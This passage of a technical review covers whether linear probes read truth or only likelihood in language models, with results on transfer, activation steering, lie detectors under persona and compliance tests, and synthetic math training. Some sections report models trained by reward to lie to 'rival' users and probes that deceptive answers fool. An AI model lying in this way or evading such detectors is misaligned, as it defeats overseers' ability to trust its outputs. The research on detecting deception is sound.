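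The objection is convincing for varied text, where a probe could pick up many different features, but weaker when each pair is a statement and its negation. A probe that detected only the association between "Beijing" and "China" would give both statements the same probability, so its loss could be no lower than 0.2, which it reaches when both probabilities are 0.4. Carefully chosen pairs can therefore rule out some features other than truth, but a low loss alone can't confirm that the feature the probe detects is truth.

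### Transfer between datasets

If a probe has found truth rather than some feature of its training statements, it should work on statements about something else. Marks and Tegmark built datasets to test this:

| Subject | Example or description | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine | one true and one false per city |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" (false) | 354 |
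| Larger numbers | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four | 1,980 |
| Smaller numbers | The same, with "smaller" | 1,980 |
| Joined statements | Two city statements with "and" or "or" | 1,500 of each |
| Companies | From Azaria and Mitchell | 1,200 |
| Common claims | Claims by a GPT-3 model with human labels | 4,450 |
| Varied facts | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish | 31,960 |

There are also negated versions of the statements about cities and Spanish words. The countries in the false city statements were drawn with the same frequencies as in the true ones, so that "China" at the end of a statement would not suggest that it was true.

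Probes trained on both sets of number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B with each of the three fitting methods. This is striking because number sizes and Spanish word meanings have almost nothing in common except that statements about them can be true or false.

*How High Is 0.6?* compares four of the transfer results, all for the difference between class means, with a classifier that uses only the words:

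| Training set | Test set | Words only | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller numbers | Spanish words | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated Spanish words | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities, affirmative | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| Larger numbers | Smaller numbers | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The last row shows why training on opposites helps. In the "larger" set, a statement that begins with a high number is usually true, and a classifier that sees only the words reaches 99% on new statements from that set. The same rule is always wrong on the "smaller" set. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model made nearly the same errors, so it was probably using the size of the numbers too. When the training data includes both sets, that rule no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to use something else.

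Transfer was also better in larger models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the most prominent differences among the number statements reflected features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, the "larger" and "smaller" statements each separated into true and false, but along opposite directions. In the 70B model, both separated along the same direction.

Likelihood could also explain the Spanish results, since true statements in that set are much more probable as text than false ones. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on 10,000 passages of nonfactual text to distinguish those ending in the most probable next token from those ending in the 100th most probable. The probe did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on some other sets, particularly those in which true statements are less probable than false ones. A direction for likely text is therefore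 a poor substitute for the directions that transferred well, though the truth probes might still rely partly on likelihood.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the information that a probe reads by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's answers. The prompt contained two labelled statements about Spanish words, then a new one followed by "This statement is:". They changed the activations around the end of the new statement, adding the probe's direction if the statement was false and subtracting it if the statement was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it would change the probe's output for an average false statement to its output for an average true one.

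Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect on false statements is

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D were normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the change raised D for false statements to 0.4, the effect would be 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A value of 0 means no effect, and a value of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does real truths. In the table, the first number in each cell is the effect of making false statements seem true, and the second is the reverse:

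| Training set | Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| | Class means | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| | Class means | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.57 / 1.02 |
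| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |
| | Class means | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

A direction learned from cities could therefore make the 13B model label most false Spanish translations as true. The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference between class means usually changed the answers most, as the example with two activations would suggest. A probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the model uses the direction the probe has found.

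The last row casts doubt on the claim that the model was responding to truth. A direction learned from likely text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, much more than the direction learned from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true Spanish statements are also likely ones. If so, the intervention needs to be repeated on true statements that are unlikely and false statements that are likely. The experiment also measured only the label, so it doesn't show whether the model would rely on the false translation in other text.

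### Later transfer tests

All the models above date from 2023 or earlier and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Studies of models released in 2024 and early 2025 support transfer between simple facts but also report many cases where it fails.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports on probes trained to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The study used seven sets of questions on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B, and two other small models gave similar results. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on the others, but in most other transfers AUC dropped a lot. Training on six of the sets didn't fix this for the seventh.

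They compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) ones. Most pairs were below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. That is too strong, because two random directions in a space of 3,584 activations would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so even 0.3 would suggest that two probes have something in common. Probes with more similar directions transferred better, but the correlation was 0.59, so similarity explains only about a third of the variation in transfer.

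How well a probe works depends on the difficulty of the task as well as its subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on tasks ranging from single facts to arithmetic and counting how many listed cities are in a given country. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes separated true from false statements about single facts by layer 4, but became accurate on arithmetic and longer counting tasks only in much later layers. Probes transferred less well between tasks as the tasks required more steps. Asking the model to assess whether each statement was correct could improve transfer between factual tasks.

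Whether truth directions appear to be general can also depend on the layer tested. Probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on affirmative statements about cities but almost always wrong on the negated ones, and this failure disappeared in the middle layers. Someone who tested only layer 7 would conclude that the probe had not found truth, but might conclude the opposite from a middle layer alone.

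*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes in the larger Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth, but not from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to those five. Probes trained on one unusual kind of lying, in which the expected behaviour was inverted, had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance. Transfer between sycophancy and the other types was better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that chat training had moved the direction for sycophancy and those for the other types apart.

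A probe trained on every type of statement at once worked on all of them. The paper presents this as evidence of a general truth direction, but such a probe could also combine separate signals. Suppose truth changes only the first activation in statements about geography and only the second in arithmetic. A probe that added the two activations would classify both types correctly, even though the model had no common representation of truth. Azizian and colleagues found this pattern. Adding the multipliers of their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. It is therefore better to test a probe on a type of statement that was absent from its training.

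### Probes compared with direct answers

A probe sometimes classifies a statement correctly when the model answers wrongly. This could mean that the model has the right information but outputs something else. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) investigated how often this explanation is correct.

They used two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets: BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science exam questions, reduced to one right and one wrong answer) and CREAK (true and false claims). For the direct answers, they compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer. They also averaged the probabilities from the two methods, with weights chosen on 500 separate examples. Accuracy is in per cent:

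| Dataset | Model | Direct answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

These figures limit how often the two methods could have disagreed. For GPT-J on SciQ, direct answers were wrong 15.9% of the time and the probe 11.4%, so the two disagreed on at least 4.5% of the questions (the difference between the error rates) and at most 27.3% (their sum). On CREAK, they must have disagreed on at least 20.6%. On BoolQ and SciQ, the direct answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

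Liu and colleagues divide the disagreements into three types:

- Confabulation: the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, while the probe is uncertain.
- Deception: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The term implies nothing about intentions.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and direct answers do better on others.

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Deception occurred in significant numbers only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. These models therefore had few cases in which the activations clearly contradicted a confident wrong answer.

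They attribute the probe's advantage "largely" to better calibration, without giving a percentage. A well-calibrated method is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The probe came close to this on all three datasets, but GPT-J's direct answers were reasonably well calibrated only on SciQ.

However, calibration can't fully explain the higher accuracy. Lowering the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.6 improves calibration but leaves the answer wrong. Accuracy improves only if the probability crosses 0.5, which could happen if the model favours one answer regardless of the question. Direct answers on CREAK were close to chance accuracy, which would also be the case if the models nearly always gave the same answer. Azaria and Mitchell reported that OPT favoured "true", and in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, forcing equal numbers of each answer raised average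 accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. Simply changing the threshold for direct answers may therefore remove part of a probe's advantage.

The comparison also favours the probe because only the probe is trained on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL further on correct answers, its direct answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe was still 1.7 points better on BoolQ. They used only one prompt for each experiment and thought better prompts could substantially change the results, especially on CREAK.

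## Whether a probe reads truth or likelihood

A probe that classifies ordinary statements correctly may be reading their likelihood instead of their truth. The true statement in a matched pair is usually the more probable text, so labeling the statements by likelihood would give mostly the same training labels as labeling them by truth. If the probe is reading likelihood, its success adds little to the surprisal results.

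The link between truth and likelihood is also strong in answers that models write themselves. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected an honest and a false answer to each of 1,486 yes-or-no questions from three open models. The honest answer had the higher likelihood in 83.1% of pairs on average, so someone could usually identify it by likelihood, without looking at any activations.

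A model trained to predict text can learn to represent truth, because truth can help with prediction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* demonstrates this with artificial text in which two neighbouring statements tend to be both true or both false. A model that can tell whether the first statement is true can better predict how the second one ends. A given probe still has to be tested to find out whether it reads such a representation or only likelihood.

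### Separating truth from likelihood

The simplest check is to compute the AUC of surprisal on the same statements as the probe. If surprisal does as well as the probe, likelihood is enough to explain the result. If the probe does better, it may be picking up information beyond likelihood, or just a more useful kind of likelihood, such as that of the critical word alone, so it makes sense to compare the probe with several versions of surprisal.

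A classifier that uses only wording can't replace the surprisal baseline. The one in *How High Is 0.6?* has no access to what the model learned in pretraining, so it can't use the fact that "Valletta" is more probable than "Brasília" after "The capital of Malta is". It can score 50% on statements that surprisal separates almost perfectly into true and false.

Another approach is to control for surprisal statistically. With r for a correlation, p for the probe's score, t for truth and ℓ for log-likelihood, the correlation between the probe's score and truth that remains after controlling for likelihood is

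r(p, t | ℓ) = [r(p, t) − r(p, ℓ) × r(ℓ, t)] / √([1 − r(p, ℓ)²] × [1 − r(ℓ, t)²])

Suppose a probe reads only likelihood, its output has a correlation of 0.9 with likelihood, and likelihood has a correlation of 0.7 with truth. The probe's correlation with truth is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the formula correctly gives zero.

The result is misleading if the researcher measures the wrong likelihood. Suppose the probe reads the likelihood of the critical word, but the researcher controls for the likelihood of the whole sentence, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The correlations with likelihood fall to 0.72 and 0.56, and the formula gives 0.39, so the probe seems to have information about truth beyond likelihood when it has none. Controlling for surprisal can also cause the opposite error by removing part of the effect of a stored fact, as controlling for the model's own plausibility ratings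 can.

The most informative test uses data in which the false statements are the likelier ones. On such data, a probe that reads likelihood will have an AUC below 0.5, while one that reads truth will stay above 0.5. Negated statements meet this condition to some extent, and the direction that Bürger and colleagues found passes the test, but the choice of layer matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, and the general truth direction for about 10%. The general direction became the stronger of the two only in the middle layers.

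Two earlier results also count against likelihood as the full explanation. Servedio and colleagues' probes kept most of their accuracy when false statements had about the same perplexity as true ones. Marks and Tegmark's probe for likely text was a poor substitute for their truth probes.

### Making the false answer likelier

Von Klinski and colleagues reversed the usual relationship between truth and likelihood with a game that awards one point for each wrong answer and none for each right one. Each round has a question, such as whether 7 is a prime number, and a line giving the correct answer. In their printed example, the model's answers in the first 16 rounds are already filled in, and 14 are wrong. The 17th round asks whether 11 is a prime number, and the researchers apply the probe to both "Yes" and "No".

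The false answer had the higher likelihood in all 100 pairs. Its mean log-likelihood was −0.001, compared with −4.383 for the true answer. (These seem to be averages per token, since the probabilities would add up to more than 1 if they were for whole answers.) A probe that read only this likelihood would have an AUC of about 0.

Two further tests set truth against other properties:

- Persona belief. The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
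- Compliance. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer has the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the false one has the right brackets, "[11]". Half the examples may swap the brackets, as the paper prints versions with both, so a preference for one shape would not explain a consistent result.

The last column of the table below comes from a larger dataset. The researchers told each model to be one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and recorded its false answers. The honest answers came from the same model acting as an ordinary assistant. The researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart.

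All the probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The table gives their AUCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B:

| Training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements, with negations | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
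| True statements after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| A similar contrast, fitted without labels | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.824 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.325 |
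| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 0.655 |
| The researchers' new probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

The probes in the first two rows, which resemble those of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, ranked the improbable true answers above the probable false ones almost without error, so likelihood is a poor explanation for their rankings. The probe in the third row did worst, at 0.399. Its training data had only true statements, so its labels separated one instruction from another rather than truth from falsehood.

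Passing the test is weaker evidence than these scores suggest, because the prompt states the correct answer just before the model's reply. A probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches that answer, even if the model had stored nothing about prime numbers. The game also makes the wrong answer likelier only within its own context. Elsewhere, "Yes" is presumably still the likelier answer to "Is 11 a prime number?", so a probe that tracked which answer is usually likelier would pass too.

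The results also depend on the model, so a probe's success in one model is weak evidence that it will succeed in another. The probe trained on plain statements scored 0.982 on the likelihood test in Llama but 0.592 in Gemma 4 31B. On persona belief, the chat version of that probe scored 0.000 in Gemma 3 27B and 1.000 in Gemma 4.

### What the compliance failures mean

Every earlier probe except one scored below 0.4 on the compliance test in Llama. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest and to follow instructions links honesty with compliance in the models' activations. This would explain why even the probe trained on plain statements failed, although its training data contained no instructions.

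Likelihood may contribute, since an answer that opens with the wrong bracket is improbable. But it is probably not the main cause, because the probes in the first two rows ranked improbable true answers correctly in the game.

The failure is less serious than an AUC of 0.07 suggests. In each pair, one answer has the wrong arithmetic and the other has the wrong format, so the test measures which error affects the probe's score more. A probe could fail this test and still rank "[13]" above "[11]". However, a practical lie detector would have to work when a model follows an instruction to say something false, and these probes may well fail in that case.

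The researchers train their new probe on additional examples in which the instruction requires a false answer. In one, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe learns to label "Yes" as true, although the model gives "No" more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate the same properties. Its AUC of 0.976 with the character prompts is better evidence, since its training data included no such characters. Its AUC on this dataset was at least 0.900 in all three models.

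A probe can pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. In Gemma 4, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on each test but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Some other property must have caused this failure. In Llama, the same probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so the probe doesn't fail merely because the model hadn't written an answer in that context.

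### Training only where two labels agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the problem with such training data in a controlled experiment. The prompt tells a model whether an access flag is set to 0 or 1. A user then asks for the flag's value, and the model should tell the truth if the user is an ally and give the opposite value if the user is a rival. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings are assigned at random in each trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

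With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. Labelling the ally trials by truth or by prescribed answer therefore gives identical training data and an identical probe. With a rival, the two are always opposite, which means that on the rival trials

AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for truth

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied in every rival trial. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials then had an AUC of 0.006 for truth on the rival trials, which is equivalent to an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The true value could still be read from the same activations, because a probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 for truth.

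The true value was therefore still readable. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including rival trials labelled with the truth.

The same argument applies to likelihood. If the true statement is the likelier one in every training pair, we can't tell from the labels whether the probe has learned truth or likelihood, and more pairs of the same kind won't help. The probe may still have learned truth, though. Two other models in the study gave rivals the same answer in every trial, whatever the flag's value, yet probes trained on their ally trials had AUCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969 on the rival trials.

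High accuracy on held-out trials of the same kind can't show whether a probe reads truth or likelihood. Jayabahu compared two probes for Llama-3.1-8B on one version of the prompt, one trained on that version and the other on a different version. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but their AUCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

The main limitation is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the successful probe may read a retained copy of it. Jayabahu therefore had models work out the value by comparing two queue lengths. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas the stated value was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against direct copying, but the models lied less consistently in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

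Being able to read the value also doesn't show that the model uses it. In the model that always lied, adding the successful probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

### False beliefs that were once accepted

Superseded theories help separate truth from likelihood because they are false, but people once wrote them down as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin in 1882. For each character, they compared false statements the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on matched topics that the character would have rejected.

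They trained a probe on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements and measured how its scores changed when Llama-3.3-70B took on a character. The protection gap is

gap = change for accepted falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

Scores fell for both kinds, but less for the accepted ones. The gap was +0.86 when a prompt described the character and +0.93 after further training on 300 answers in the character's voice, and it was positive for all 15 characters with either method. These figures are not on a scale from 0 to 1, so they don't mean that the model came close to treating the falsehoods as true.

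The researchers rescaled the scores so that false statements in the calibration data averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After the training on 300 answers, falsehoods accepted at the time averaged 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. True statements accepted at the time averaged 0.86. When challenged, the trained models defended the accepted falsehoods only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for the accepted truths.

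Likelihood could explain the protection gap. In a conversation with Darwin, a statement about the aether is more probable than a falsehood he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence. In response, they trained another probe to separate accepted from rejected falsehoods, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. This is good evidence that the truth probe doesn't simply detect what the character would accept, but weaker evidence that it doesn't track likelihood, which also depends on wording and topic.

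A better argument is that role-play affected falsehoods and truths differently. A character who rejects a modern truth is unlikely to state it, so a probe that reads likelihood should score such truths lower than truths the character accepts. Neither prompting nor the lighter training clearly produced this difference. The statements appeared in the user's turn, where the character's opinions may have little effect on likelihood, but the results were similar when the researchers placed them in the model's own turn.

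More intensive character training lowered the scores of rejected truths by 0.146 relative to accepted ones on the rescaled measure. The effect appeared with a probe retrained on the new model but not with the original probe. It could reflect a change in how the model represents truth, a change in likelihood or a difference between the two probes. In a separate test of behaviour, the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, which suggests that the model itself changed but doesn't show what the probe reads.

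The study gives fairly firm evidence that a role-playing model can assert a character's false beliefs while a truth probe's scores for those beliefs barely rise. To test whether the protection gap reflects truth rather than likelihood, researchers could measure each statement's surprisal with and without the character, then check whether the gap remains after controlling for the change in surprisal.

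### Typos, word order and translation

Researchers can also vary likelihood by making statements less familiar without changing their meaning. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this to four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements. They inserted typos or stray punctuation, reordered words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

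They calculated each altered dataset's average perplexity and the AUC of three methods on it. Two were probes, one linear and one with the same network layers as Azaria and Mitchell's. The third was P(True), which involves asking a direct question and comparing the answers. They trained new probes on each altered dataset, so an old probe's failure to transfer can't explain a fall in AUC.

On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, all three methods had AUCs of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC then fell as perplexity rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear one and −0.64 for P(True). (The appendix gives the two probes' slopes the other way round, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

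The direction of these slopes is easier to interpret than their size. In a regression with one predictor, a fully standardised slope equals the correlation, so it must lie between −1 and 1. Haller and colleagues report −1.76 for the same model on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and −5.30 for Llama-3.1-70B, so they must have standardised in some other way. If the slope still depends on the units of perplexity, a model whose perplexities vary little will have a steeper slope for the same loss of AUC. The larger model's steep slope is therefore weak evidence that its knowledge is more fragile. Not every model showed a clear decline, as the slopes for two Gemma models were close to zero on most datasets.

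Perplexity also doesn't explain the effects of two of the changes. Translation reduced the probes' AUC more than the other changes did, but it didn't measurably raise perplexity. Negation lowered the AUC of P(True) without affecting perplexity or the probes' AUC.

### Shallow knowledge or harder reading

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training text. They found that the AUC fell about as steeply on exam questions the model had answered correctly, so a lack of the relevant facts doesn't explain the decline.

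However, the model had answered those questions in their original wording. A typo can turn the critical word into an unfamiliar series of tokens, which the model must identify before it can use any stored fact. Up to five random changes could make a short statement such as "Valletta is a city in Malta" hard to read even for a person who knows the answer. If the model failed to identify the word, the AUC would be lower however well the model had stored the fact.

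The design of the probes may also contribute. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original statements and reused it for the altered ones, although a model may need more layers to process damaged text. They also pooled all topics before splitting the statements at random, so statements about the same city could appear in both training and test data. Part of the original AUC may therefore come from facts the probe learned from the labels, and typos would make the names harder to match.

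Difficulty reading the text seems a good explanation for the drop from typos and punctuation changes. It is a less obvious explanation for translation, since the French and Spanish sentences didn't have measurably higher perplexity. The drop on translated statements fits the view that the model retrieves some facts more easily in English, which would be a real limit on its knowledge. Errors in the machine translation could also explain it, especially if they changed whether a statement was true.

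Neither explanation implies that the probes read likelihood. The alterations affect both true and false statements, and they could obscure a difference in truth as easily as a difference in likelihood. Researchers could test the two explanations more directly by asking the model to restore each altered statement to ordinary English. If the AUC stayed low for the statements it restored correctly, difficulty reading the altered text would be a poor explanation. If the AUC fell only for statements it couldn't restore, there would be little reason to call the model's knowledge shallow.

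## How training text decides which falsehoods surprise a model

Pretraining doesn't reward truth, so the simplest reason a false statement might surprise a model is that people write it less often than the true one. To test whether anything besides frequency matters, researchers need to know how often each true and false statement occurs in the training text. They can't know this for web text, so the experiments train new models on text written for the purpose.

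### One correct and one wrong solution per problem

Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematics problems (arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives) with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appears twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, the correct answer is 2x + 15. The wrong solutions differ between two experiments:

- Random errors. One step contains a plausible mistake, so the answer might be 2x + 11. Other problems contain other mistakes.
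- A consistent false rule. Every problem of the same type contains the same mistake. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer is 6x + 5 − 4x = 2x + 5.

A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution half the probability in both experiments. The aggregate share tests this by counting every wrong solution that the generator could have written, which is 12 per problem on average for random errors. Pair accuracy counts only the one in the training text. Each figure is an average over four training runs:

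| Parameters | Random errors, pair accuracy | Random errors, aggregate share | False rule, aggregate share | False rule, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest model gave the correct solution nine points more probability than frequency alone would explain. Training on a second text from a different generator gave almost the same result, 59.4%. This preference for correct solutions is real but much smaller than the pair accuracy of 87.4% suggests.

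Small models give some probability to solutions that never occurred in training, which can hide a preference, so the smaller models' low shares don't show that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related text with no errors, the largest gave the correct solution 99.7% of the probability on a list of 18 solutions, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%.

The consistent false rule did as well as correct mathematics. The shares are slightly below 50% largely because of the length difference described earlier. Each problem here has only one wrong solution, so mass splitting can't affect the result.

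When errors follow a consistent rule, the more common solution is usually less surprising to the model. When 60% of the solutions in the training text followed the false rule, the false solution was less surprising in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, that rose to 90% of pairs. When the errors were random instead, with four for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, even though it made up only 20% of the training text.

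Krestnikov also tested a consistent rule in ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed list, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text had a pair accuracy of 46% to 49%, so they did not favor the original text over the altered text.

### Two withdrawn experiments and one exception

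A model can learn correct solutions from a few rules that apply to every problem, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. Krestnikov therefore suspected that models prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description. He built two experiments to test this and has since withdrawn both as evidence for it.

One experiment used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random each time, so the model could learn the rules but couldn't predict which one a problem would use. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, and the first version of the paper relied on this jump. The whole jump came from mass splitting, in which the model divides its probability among the false rules, and the aggregate share barely changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%.

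The other experiment used a single false rule for multiplication and made it longer or shorter:

a × b + T[|a| mod L]

T is a table of L numbers, and the remainder of a divided by L picks one of them. Suppose that L is 4 and the table lists 3, −2, 5 and 1 for remainders of 0, 1, 2 and 3. For 6 × 7 the remainder is 2, so the false answer is 42 + 5 = 47. A longer table gives the rule a longer description, so the correct answer's share should rise with L. These are the results for the 86-million-parameter models:

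| Correct answer compared with | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 16 | L = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false answer in the training text | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| Every answer the table could give | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The share rises only in the first row. This is another example of mass splitting, because a model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over all the entries. When all the entries are counted, the length of the table makes little difference, so there is no good evidence that models favour the shorter description.

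The result for L = 1 is an exception to the finding about consistent rules. With one entry in the table, the rule always adds the same number to the product, so it is as consistent as a false rule can be. The correct answer still had a share of 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest, and the lengths of the solutions matched. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation but points out that this rule changes only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the rest correct. If later steps also contain multiplications, correct products would be more common in the training text than false ones, and frequency could explain the exception.

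### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment kept the list of possible wrong solutions fixed, at about 17 per problem, and changed only how the generator chose among them. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, and the test problems did not occur in their training text:

| How the generator chose the error | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
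| By a formula the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 47.6–48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 48.6–49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| One consistent false rule (for comparison) | 49.3–50.7% |

The models assigned lower probability to errors only when they couldn't predict them. The formula in the second row is as strict as any other rule, but the models didn't learn it and treated its errors like random ones.

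Krestnikov's other figures make it doubtful that the models preferred the false solutions when those were easy to predict, despite the shares of about 44%. A model with 474 million parameters gave about 43% of the probability to the correct solution, about 24% to the wrong solution that the last digit selected, and the remaining third to solutions that the digit ruled out. A model that had fully learned the pattern and copied its frequencies would give 50% each to the correct solution and the selected one. This model seems to have learned the pattern only partly and to have become less certain of the correct arithmetic. Krestnikov says that his data can't distinguish such a loss of confidence from a real shift towards the false solutions.

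These models are all small and trained mostly on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. If the same holds for web text, surprisal should expose mistakes that people make in many different ways, such as misremembered dates. It should do much worse on a misconception that people repeat in the same form, unless the correct version is more common in the training text.

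### What a model gains by registering a falsehood

These experiments explain why a false ending might be improbable, but not why a model would have an internal state that marks the statement as false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, proposes that training might produce such a state because false statements tend to appear near other false ones in text, as true statements do near true ones, so registering a falsehood helps the model predict what follows. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

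To check whether falsehoods cluster, the researchers used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled 71,274 mentions of events. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled "certainly false". Two mentions from the same article both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance. If one mention is labelled false, the chance that another mention in the same article is too rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

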